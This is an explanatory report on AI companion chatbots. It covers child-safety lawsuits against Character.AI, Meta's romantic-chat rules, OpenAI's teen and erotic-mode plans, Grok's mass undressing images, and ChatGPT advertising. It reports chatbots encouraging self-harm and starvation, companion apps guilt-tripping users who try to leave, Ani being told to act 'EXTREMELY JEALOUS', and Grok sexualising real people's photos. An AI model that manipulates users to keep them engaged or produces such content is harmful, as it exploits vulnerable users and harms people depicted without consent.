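Kentucky alleges that in 2025 one Character.AI chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended starving to lose weight, and that another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. That March, a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had mocked their mental illness and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. If the email is genuine, the company had direct notice of the problem eight months before it closed open-ended chat to minors.

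The general accusation is that Character.AI designed its characters "to entice children in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". Kentucky says that the founders rushed out a product they knew could manipulate people. It also considers the 2025 restrictions inadequate, because a child could evade them with a false birthdate and could still use the Stories feature to set up romantic or violent scenes between characters. Kentucky wants civil penalties and a court order against the practices.

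These are one side's claims. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the quoted chats are unclear and that the filing does not give the ages of everyone involved, though Kentucky says that some were children. A chatbot asked to play a villain may produce cruel lines, and an excerpt would not show the request. Character.AI did not immediately reply to Reuters, but has previously said that it prioritises users' safety. Google, which Kentucky did not sue, said it did not help develop Character.AI's products. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the reported behaviour that October and could not. One journalist's attempt is weak evidence of what happened in 2025, but it is consistent with the company having improved its filters.

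In 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI remove chatbots based on copyrighted Disney characters, complaining that some were sexually exploitative and were damaging its reputation. Character.AI said it had removed them. Disney was protecting its films and theme parks, but its demand also took some of the characters most attractive to small children off the platform.

Character.AI's rule against open-ended chat with minors may not survive the company's bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, has offered more than $32 million for the platform. It is backed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm,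 which Character.AI named only after the judge made identifying the backer a condition of the auction.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. It commits the buyer to "high safety and privacy standards" but does not state whether open-ended chat will stay closed to teenagers. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026.

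### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Lawsuits tend to involve the worst conversations. A Harvard Business School team led by Julian De Freitas, who shares a surname with the Character.AI founder, looked for a more ordinary way a companion chatbot might put engagement ahead of its user. Its 2025 working paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye.

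The researchers collected 1,200 farewells, 200 from each of six apps, and sorted the replies by type. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, or hinted at a secret or a photo that the user would miss. Others ignored the goodbye, and in a few the character grabbed the user by the arm. In five of the apps, including Character.AI and Replika, an average of 37% of replies used at least one such tactic. Character.AI's share was 26.5%, and the highest was PolyBuzz's, at 59%. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used these tactics, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

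The team then tested the tactics in four experiments with 3,300 American adults. Participants chatted with a companion, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. People sent up to 14 times as many messages after the most effective manipulative replies as after the neutral reply. People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment did not explain the effect.

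However, participants who noticed the manipulation also said they would be more likely to abandon the app and speak badly of it. A reply that makes users feel guilty therefore succeeds if the company measures minutes per session, but may be a mistake if it measures how many subscribers are still paying after six months. Companion apps have trouble keeping users for long, so they have some reason to care about renewals, but a fall in renewals takes months to appear, while a longer session appears the same day.

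The study does not show that anyone designed these replies. A model trained on romantic fiction may well have learned that lovers object when someone leaves. It could also have picked up the habit from users' ratings, much as ChatGPT learned to flatter. But a company that tracks session length would have little reason to remove the habit. The participants were adults, and teenagers may be more or less susceptible.

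### Whether companions help lonely people

Strict limits could also harm any users who benefit from companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a week-long experiment, participants felt less lonely after each daily session. The improvement seemed to come largely from feeling heard.

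Another study, by Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford, surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika. Thirty of them said, without being asked directly, that Replika had stopped them from attempting or considering suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people who feel that an app saved them are more likely to still be using it. But thirty such reports are hard to dismiss, particularly since many of these students were already lonelier than their peers.

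These results are compatible with OpenAI and MIT's finding that the heaviest ChatGPT users were lonelier and more dependent. A conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening even if a habit of several hours a day takes time away from friends. None of these studies included minors, so the argument that companions relieve teenage loneliness relies mostly on extrapolating from adults, as does part of the argument against companions.

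The evidence supports limits on time and romantic role-play more clearly than it supports a complete ban. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers, a policy that is easier to enforce and to defend in court than a rule about what a good conversation contains. The ban also took characters away from teenagers who found them comforting and never came to harm.

### Meta's rules on romantic talk

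Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, needed income from chatbots much less. It makes nearly all its money from advertising and gains when people spend longer on its apps. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented AI companions as an answer to loneliness. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants many more.

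In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

The standards permitted chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A chatbot could tell a child that they were physically attractive but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. In effect, the standards marked the limit of what the company would tolerate, and few people outside the company would defend that limit.

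Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and deleted the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Three departments and an ethicist had approved the document, and the rule had a careful cutoff at the age of 13, which casts doubt on his explanation, though mistakes are possible in a document of this size. Stone also admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

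How often teenagers encountered such behaviour is uncertain. The *Wall Street Journal* found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to under-18s over 30 days. Meta did not publish the data behind this estimate, and even a low rate can mean many conversations when so many teenagers use the chatbots.

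Internal messages made public in January 2026, from a child-safety lawsuit against Meta by New Mexico's attorney general, give some idea of why the rules were so loose. Reuters reported that in early 2024 Meta's child-safety staff had objected to romantic companions that could involve minors. According to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg thought the policy should be "less restrictive than proposed" and wanted to present it in terms of choice and non-censorship. Other messages indicated that staff had pushed for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

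Meta replied that New Mexico had picked its documents selectively, and that the same records showed Zuckerberg had directed that explicit companions not be available to younger users. Both accounts can be true, since a ban on explicit talk can still allow romantic talk.

The messages do not mention revenue, and the policy could reflect a belief in free choice rather than a wish for engagement. But some evidence supports a commercial motive. Former employees told Reuters in 2025 that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for introducing companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta sells its users' attention, so boring chatbots are a commercial problem for it.

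Meta responded faster to publicity than it had to its own staff. Within weeks of the Reuters report, it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to stop discussing self-harm and eating disorders with them. In October 2025, it announced the parental controls that its managers had turned down the year before. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters everywhere until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

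Regulators also responded to the scandal. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, whose companions have raised separate concerns about sexual content. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after a launch. It used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the companies still had to tell it about decisions like the ones Meta had made in private.

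### OpenAI's attempt to separate teenagers from adults

Many teenagers used ChatGPT as a companion, though OpenAI had not set out to build one for them. The company turned towards rules for minors after the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. In August 2025, his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking help and had assisted with his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility.

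A month later, the company introduced parental controls. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as voice and memory. Linked teenage accounts also get stricter limits on sexual and romantic role-play, and OpenAI may alert the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. The controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager accepts the link. The teenager can later remove the link, but the parent is notified.

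In January 2026, OpenAI began to widely introduce age prediction, which does not depend on parents. A program estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and how the person uses it. Users classified as minors get the restricted version. Adults classified as minors by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

Any program that tries to identify minors makes two kinds of mistake, which harm different people. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that the program catches 90 of them but also flags 45 of the 900 adults. Ten minors then get the adult version, and a third of the people in the restricted version are adults, some of whom will be annoyed enough to cancel. If OpenAI makes the program less sensitive, it will annoy fewer paying adults but miss more teenagers. Without lawsuits, the missed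 teenagers' families would bear most of the resulting harm. Sam Altman promised in September 2025 that the company would treat users as minors when it was in doubt, which shifts more of the burden to OpenAI. The company has not published error rates that would let outsiders check whether it does this.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the program to work. Altman cited the ability to restrict answers by age when announcing that the company would allow erotic content for verified adults. Relaxing the rules for adults therefore depended on reliably identifying teenagers and protecting them with a tighter standard.

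In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. The company said it would encourage learning and real-world support and have stronger protections. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested it and published the results in October. The testers judged that the safeguards did not work as advertised and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

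Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programmes, said that parents would expect from OpenAI's announcements that the chatbot would warn them if their child was in trouble, would not behave like the child's friend, and would help with learning instead of doing the homework. He said the new version did not act "that differently" from the old one in any of these respects.

Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, and testers looking for failures will find more than an average teenager would. But it does not always oppose OpenAI. It had found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, and earlier in 2026 it had worked with the company on a proposed child-safety measure for the California ballot. Its criticism is also quite specific, since it compares the product with OpenAI's own description of it.

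A teenage version can attract cautious parents and schools, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to offer one. But the benefit depends on what parents believe about the product, and they seldom see the conversations. Torney said the lack of improvement was "not going to be apparent to a parent".

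## Sexual content at xAI and OpenAI

Altman promised erotic content for verified adults, which would have taken OpenAI into a market that Elon Musk's xAI had already entered. Demand is considerable. About one in five American adults have chatted with an AI program to simulate a romantic partner, according to a Brigham Young University institute cited in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*. xAI loosened the rules for its chatbot, Grok, in 2025 and kept a "Spicy" mode even after an international scandal. OpenAI shelved its plan in March 2026, before launch.

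### xAI's push for popularity

Musk founded xAI in 2023, when OpenAI already had a long lead, and promoted Grok as an edgier alternative to "woke" chatbots. He was annoyed that Grok usually ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among the free apps in Apple's store. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, is based on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, the social network that xAI took over in March 2025.

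In spring 2025, xAI asked the team that shapes Grok's answers to sign a waiver warning that the job would expose them to sexual and violent material that might cause "psychological stress". Musk left his government post in May and began spending much of his time at xAI, where he championed a new measure, "user active seconds", of how long people spent talking to Grok. OpenAI's managers mainly tracked whether people came back.

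xAI also changed Grok's training data. At first, it told staff to skip sexual material when reviewing data, so that the model would not learn to produce it. Two of the people interviewed said the company had dropped that rule by summer 2025. One employee who worked on the image generator was told it was fine to label AI-made nudes. Another said the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

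Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. In hidden instructions that the *Post* found in the website's source code, xAI told Ani to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from users and to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". Another companion was told to ask a question or tell a story whenever the conversation stalled. xAI wrote Ani's possessiveness into its prompt, whereas the Harvard team that studied companion apps could not show that anyone had designed the apps' clingy replies to users who said goodbye.

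For most of 2025, xAI's safety team consisted of two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI. X usually screened pictures by comparing them with a database of known illegal ones, which does not catch new pictures made by an AI model.

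The problem was already public. A June 2025 post about how Grok would edit photographs of real women or undress them drew more than 27 million views. The employee who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. In early December, three senior staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. That month, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them.

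The waiver and the companions' instructions are good documentary evidence that xAI deliberately loosened its rules. The evidence that managers ignored warnings is weaker because it depends on two people's accounts. Some of the former employees spoke anonymously, and people who have left a company may judge it harshly. Musk and xAI did not answer the *Post*'s questions.

### The undressing images

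On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Many users then asked Grok's account on X to do the same to photographs of other people, mostly women, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

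Conger and colleagues at the *New York Times* estimated how many of these images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, made a separate estimate.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered by the estimate | 31 December–8 January | 29 December–8 January |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
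| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men and children |
| Share of all images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated number | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The Center's total is higher partly because it counted more kinds of people. It also counted anyone in revealing clothing, including swimwear. Neither estimate appears to depend on whether the person consented, so both probably include some pictures that people made of themselves, as Musk did. The Center also has a history of conflict with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January. Even the newspaper's lower figure, reached by a different method, is very large.

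The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok. This does not contradict the estimate, because the Center also counted images of children in underwear or sexual poses.

xAI's commercial figures looked strong during the scandal. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history, though he did not mention the images. Average daily downloads of the Grok app worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than over the same dates in December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Grok reached Apple's top ten, and Musk celebrated its rise on X. Neither figure measures how many people came to make undressed images of someone,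 and some new users probably came because they had read about the scandal.

xAI tightened its rules in two steps. On 8 January it limited image-making on X to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. However, the separate Grok app still made pictures for nothing, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported. Critics accused the company of charging for abuse. Payment details do make an abuser easier to trace, but the limit allowed anyone with a subscription to carry on.

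On 14 January, xAI said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok's account on X to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). The account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. xAI promised to block such images on Grok's app and website only where they were illegal, and the *Post* found that Americans could still make them in the app.

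Abuse continued for months, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026). In February, Grok still made sexualised pictures of people after users told it those people did not consent. In April, NBC News found Grok publicly posting sexualised images of actors and pop stars.

Musk said Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of each country or state, and he blamed unexpected results on users who tricked it. Under this principle, the law is the only standard, so the company gives a woman no protection from people who use Grok to undress her in photographs if she lives somewhere that has not yet outlawed it.

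### The investigations and the EU's ban

Authorities in Britain, Canada, India, Malaysia, Brazil, California and the European Union began investigations. French prosecutors summoned Musk in April 2026 for questioning about several matters, including alleged complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, but he did not appear. US lawmakers asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. Removal would have hurt xAI sooner than most court cases could.

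The European Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Eleven months after the images spread, Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed more AI rules or only needed to enforce the ones it had.

The EU AI Act's ban on "nudification" began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not put an AI system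 on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against this material, such as abuse detection.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, whose revenue was $18.7 billion in 2025. If regulators counted all of that, the maximum fine would be about $1.3 billion. If they counted only the AI unit's $3.2 billion, it would be about $220 million.

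The ban covers Grok's app and website as well as X, which closes the gap xAI left in January. But its wording may not cover everything that happened then. Many of the January images showed women in bikinis, and such pictures do not obviously show intimate parts or an explicit act. Regulators or courts will have to decide which images the ban covers. The ban does not prevent a company from offering erotic fiction about invented adults, which is closer to what OpenAI had planned.

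### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, less than three weeks after the block on X, and then prepared to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended prospectus, warned that "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried "heightened risks", including nonconsensual or exploitative imagery, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on where the company could sell its products. It disclosed investigations and class-action lawsuits over sexualised images, and said that the company had already lost access to certain markets because of regulators' actions. It also warned that Apple or Google could suspend the company's apps for breaking their content rules.

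SpaceX also warned in the prospectus that new laws might force it to "modify, restrict, or discontinue" its less constrained modes, which could harm the business. It therefore presented both the modes and their removal as commercial risks. US law requires companies to list such risks, so listing them does not mean that SpaceX expected them to happen. Still, SpaceX evidently knew that the modes could harm its business and continued to offer them.

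It is unclear how much Grok's sexual content earns. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Grok had 1.9 million paying subscribers at the end of March. At the lowest US price of $10 a month, those subscribers would bring in about $230 million a year, but SpaceX does not say how many of them pay for sexual content. The company had set aside $530 million for possible losses in litigation, only some of which involves Grok.

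Advertising sales fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026, the quarter of the scandal. SpaceX attributed the fall to an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. The published figures do not show whether the images also drove some advertisers away. SpaceX also acknowledged that downloads and use of Grok had sometimes fallen, so the surge in January may not have lasted.

### OpenAI's erotic mode

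Altman announced the plan in October 2025, the month of OpenAI's internal "Code Orange" over competition. He said the company would "treat adult users like adults". Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the announcement surprised many of OpenAI's staff and executives. The mode would have offered erotic conversation in text but no pornographic pictures, audio or video, so it could not have produced images like those on X.

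OpenAI first planned to allow sexual content in December 2025, then moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the plan again, saying it wanted to focus on other products (Sherwood News). On 25 March, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

The first organised opposition came from OpenAI's own committee of experts on well-being. They unanimously opposed the plan when the company briefed them in January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One adviser, referring to people who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The advisers had no veto, and OpenAI kept working on the mode for about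 two more months.

The age-prediction program's errors supported their second argument. At one point it mistook 12% of minors for adults, according to a *Journal* report relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. About 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the program would have treated roughly 12 million of them as adults. Fewer would have seen erotic text, since many would not have asked for it. The *Financial Times* later gave an error rate of more than 10%. OpenAI replied that its program met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

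OpenAI's engineers also struggled to make its models produce sexual content reliably after teaching them to avoid it. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

Some employees doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. One senior employee left because of the plan and told the *Financial Times* that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family" (Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026)). Some investors also questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to two people familiar with the matter. Engadget adds that the scandal over Grok had made investors more nervous.

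The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. This fits the timing, since work had continued despite the advisers' unanimous opposition. But OpenAI was also cutting back on what it called "side quests" and closed its video generator, Sora, in the same week. It might therefore have dropped the erotic mode even if no investor had complained. Publicly, the company said it first wanted to study the long-term effects of erotic chats and emotional attachment, because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence".

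OpenAI has not formally abandoned the idea of an adult-content mode for ChatGPT. In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper *Crítica* reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained in force.

### Whether adults should decide for themselves

Adults can legally buy erotic novels and films, and when a chatbot writes a love scene between invented characters for an adult, nobody else is involved. A large company that refuses to allow this imposes its own taste on millions of people. It may also send them to smaller apps that attract less scrutiny and may have weaker safeguards. Musk has defended Grok on similar grounds, saying that in the United States it allows nudity of "imaginary adult humans" comparable to what an R-rated film may show.

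This argument does not justify the January images. The user who requested a picture chose freely, but the woman in it did not consent, and she bore most of the harm. The belief that adults should make their own choices is as much a reason to forbid undressing real people in images as to allow erotic fiction.

The advisers worried that users themselves could become dependent. A person may freely start talking to a chatbot and later find it hard to stop, especially if the company has told the chatbot to act jealous. The evidence for this is limited, because the research linking heavy ChatGPT use to dependence did not establish cause or examine erotica. Many countries also let adults gamble and drink, but regulate who may buy and how companies may sell. The risk of dependence is therefore a better argument against characters like Ani, whose instructions were designed to retain users, than against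 erotic writing in general.

The risk to minors is harder to answer, at least with the technology OpenAI had in early 2026. Requiring every adult to show an identity document would keep out most teenagers, but many adults would not want a company to connect their passport to their sexual fantasies. If OpenAI launches the mode before age checks improve, it has to accept some loss of privacy or some exposure of children to sexual content. Its decision to wait was therefore reasonable, even for someone who accepts Altman's principle.

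### Why investors objected to one plan and not the other

No shareholder of xAI or SpaceX seems to have publicly demanded stricter rules for Grok. In May 2026, two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety organisations warned prospective buyers of SpaceX shares about "unpriced risks" from xAI, in a letter described by Encode. Three large public pension funds also criticised SpaceX that month, but their objections concerned its governance plans (NYC Comptroller, 2026). Investors may have complained about Grok in private. Complaints by OpenAI's investors were private until someone told the *Financial Times*.

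The sources do not explain the difference, but the companies' positions suggest several reasons. OpenAI had only planned its mode, so cancelling it meant giving up only potential revenue. xAI had already launched its features, and its usage was rising. OpenAI also needed its investors' goodwill to raise more money, whereas Musk would hold more than half of the votes at SpaceX after the share sale. Those who bought shares presumably knew and accepted his style.

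The possible gain also mattered more to xAI. If sexual content added $300 million a year to either company's revenue, that would be more than 9% of what SpaceX's AI unit took in during 2025, but only 0.6% of the roughly $50 billion a year that OpenAI was earning by late 2026. OpenAI also had more to lose, because it was trying to win business customers and already faced at least eight lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for users' deaths. Another death, this time after erotic conversations, would have been very damaging in court.

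Finally, SpaceX investors were buying into rockets and satellite internet as well as Grok. The scandal might have ruined a company that sold only a chatbot, but it was one of many risks in SpaceX's prospectus. It did not visibly reduce what investors would pay, since SpaceX's private valuation rose above $1 trillion when it bought xAI weeks later.

Tracey Follows, a futurist interviewed by Axios, expects that most large AI companies that sell to businesses will stay out of erotica and that more entrepreneurial firms will take the market, much as Character.AI did with the kind of chatbot that Google had held back.

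## Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, about six weeks before it shelved its erotic mode. Advertising can make each extra message profitable for the developer, whereas under a flat subscription each one costs the developer money.

### What an extra message earns

ChatGPT Go, a low-cost subscription that carries advertisements, costs $8 a month in the United States. The table uses that price, but its other figures are invented: computing costs 0.2 cents a message, one message in ten carries an advertisement, and each advertisement brings in 4 cents.

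| Messages a month | $8 subscription, no advertising | $8 subscription with advertising | Free plan with advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $7 left after computing | $9 | $1 |
| 1,000 | $6 | $10 | $2 |

When a subscriber sends 500 more messages, the company loses $1 without advertising and gains $1 with it. An extra message is profitable when its chance of carrying an advertisement, multiplied by what the advertisement earns, exceeds the message's computing cost. In this example, the chance has to be above 5%.

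The chance of seeing an advertisement depends on the topic. The research firm SE Ranking analysed 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States in July 2026 and found advertisements with about 26% of them, according to Search Engine Journal. At the invented prices, such a prompt earns about a cent, five times its cost, while a request for a poem may earn nothing. Most campaigns include bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, Axios (2026) reported, so OpenAI has less to gain from idle chat than from conversations that lead to a purchase.

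OpenAI's advertising sales have grown quickly from a small base. They were running at $100 million a year in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, and at $1 billion by the end of August. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) gives ChatGPT's audience as 1.2 billion people a week. At $2 billion a year, advertising would bring in about 14 cents per person per month, enough to pay for 70 messages at the invented cost per message. This average includes subscribers and people in countries without advertisements, so people who see them bring in more.

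The $3 billion rate is about 6% of the roughly $50 billion a year that OpenAI was earning from all sources in November. In April the company expected $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026, according to The Daily Upside, and it projected $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). If sales grew steadily between the published rates, advertising revenue for 2026 will be a little under $1 billion. That shortfall gives OpenAI a reason to show more advertisements or put them in more valuable places. It has already signed deals with two advertising-technology firms to fill unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

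### OpenAI's rules and how they have changed

Competition at first delayed the advertisements. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT, according to PPC Land. The following month, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

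OpenAI selects advertisements with a separate system from the one that writes replies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that this system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching advertisements, while a specially trained language model interprets the chat and selects candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that an auction follows. The winning advertisement usually appears below the answer with a label. The model that wrote the answer has no access to the advertisement unless the user chooses to share it.

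OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out the company's current rules. Only the free and Go plans carry advertisements. Free users can turn them off, but they then get fewer messages and no image generation. OpenAI does not show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, but it relies partly on an age-prediction program that mistakes some minors for adults. It also shows advertisements to people who have not logged in, and limits these to material suitable for all audiences. It has no account information to check these users' ages.

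OpenAI has loosened some of its advertising rules since the launch. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that advertisements could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The current rules still exclude mental health and politics, but they now refer to "personal health" rather than "health" and allow some health and financial advertisers that meet extra conditions. A user comparing sleeping aids might be shopping or describing an illness, and OpenAI's software has to determine which. Search Engine Journal noted in August or later that OpenAI had not updated its February post to match the current rules.

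OpenAI also said in February that it would put the most relevant advertisement first, but it now considers advertisers' bids as well. It has added picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, chatbots that businesses pay for and that users can talk to after clicking an advertisement (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). These changes don't break the promise about ChatGPT's own answers, but a user who clicks through to a Sponsored Agent moves from an assistant that is supposed to be impartial to one that a seller pays for, and the two converse in much the same way.

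### Anthropic's refusal and other companies' choices

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertising, and it bought a Super Bowl commercial to publicise the decision. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out both sponsored links beside a conversation and paid influence on the answers. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore causes such as stress or habits, while a developer that sells advertising also has a reason to look for a sale. Anthropic argues that even advertisements kept separate from the answers reward a company when people stay longer and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also expects advertising to expand once revenue targets depend on it.

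This decision costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from usage fees and has a smaller public audience. Being free of advertising also helps Claude stand out from a larger rival, so in this case commercial interest supports the stricter rule. Charging by usage has a drawback too, since Anthropic earns more when a business customer's task takes more text. The company accepts that others may reasonably choose differently. If it needs to revisit the policy, it promises only to be open about its reasons.

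The other large companies fall between these two positions. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their products. By default, Google puts advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Microsoft sells advertisements in Copilot's search answers. The AI search company Perplexity lets Americans buy products directly but does not present its product listings as sponsored.

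Meta uses its assistant for product discovery and ad targeting, but has not disclosed any paid placement in the chat. If conversations help Meta target advertisements, it gains when people reveal more about themselves, even if the chat contains none. xAI belongs to the same company as X, which sells advertising, so it can profit from the attention that Grok's public replies attract. xAI's rules for advertising inside Grok are less clear.

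Sellers have good reason to advertise in chatbots. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, whose experiment is described below, cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. Amazon advertises in ChatGPT even though it blocks the programs OpenAI uses to collect web pages, according to Scanlon's *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers* (2026).

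### What happens when a model is told to favour a sponsor

Researchers have tested what models do when the company running them asks them to promote a sponsor. These tests resemble a travel site or shop using its own chatbot to recommend what it sells. The results are not evidence about advertisements in ChatGPT, because OpenAI says it does not ask the model to promote sponsors.

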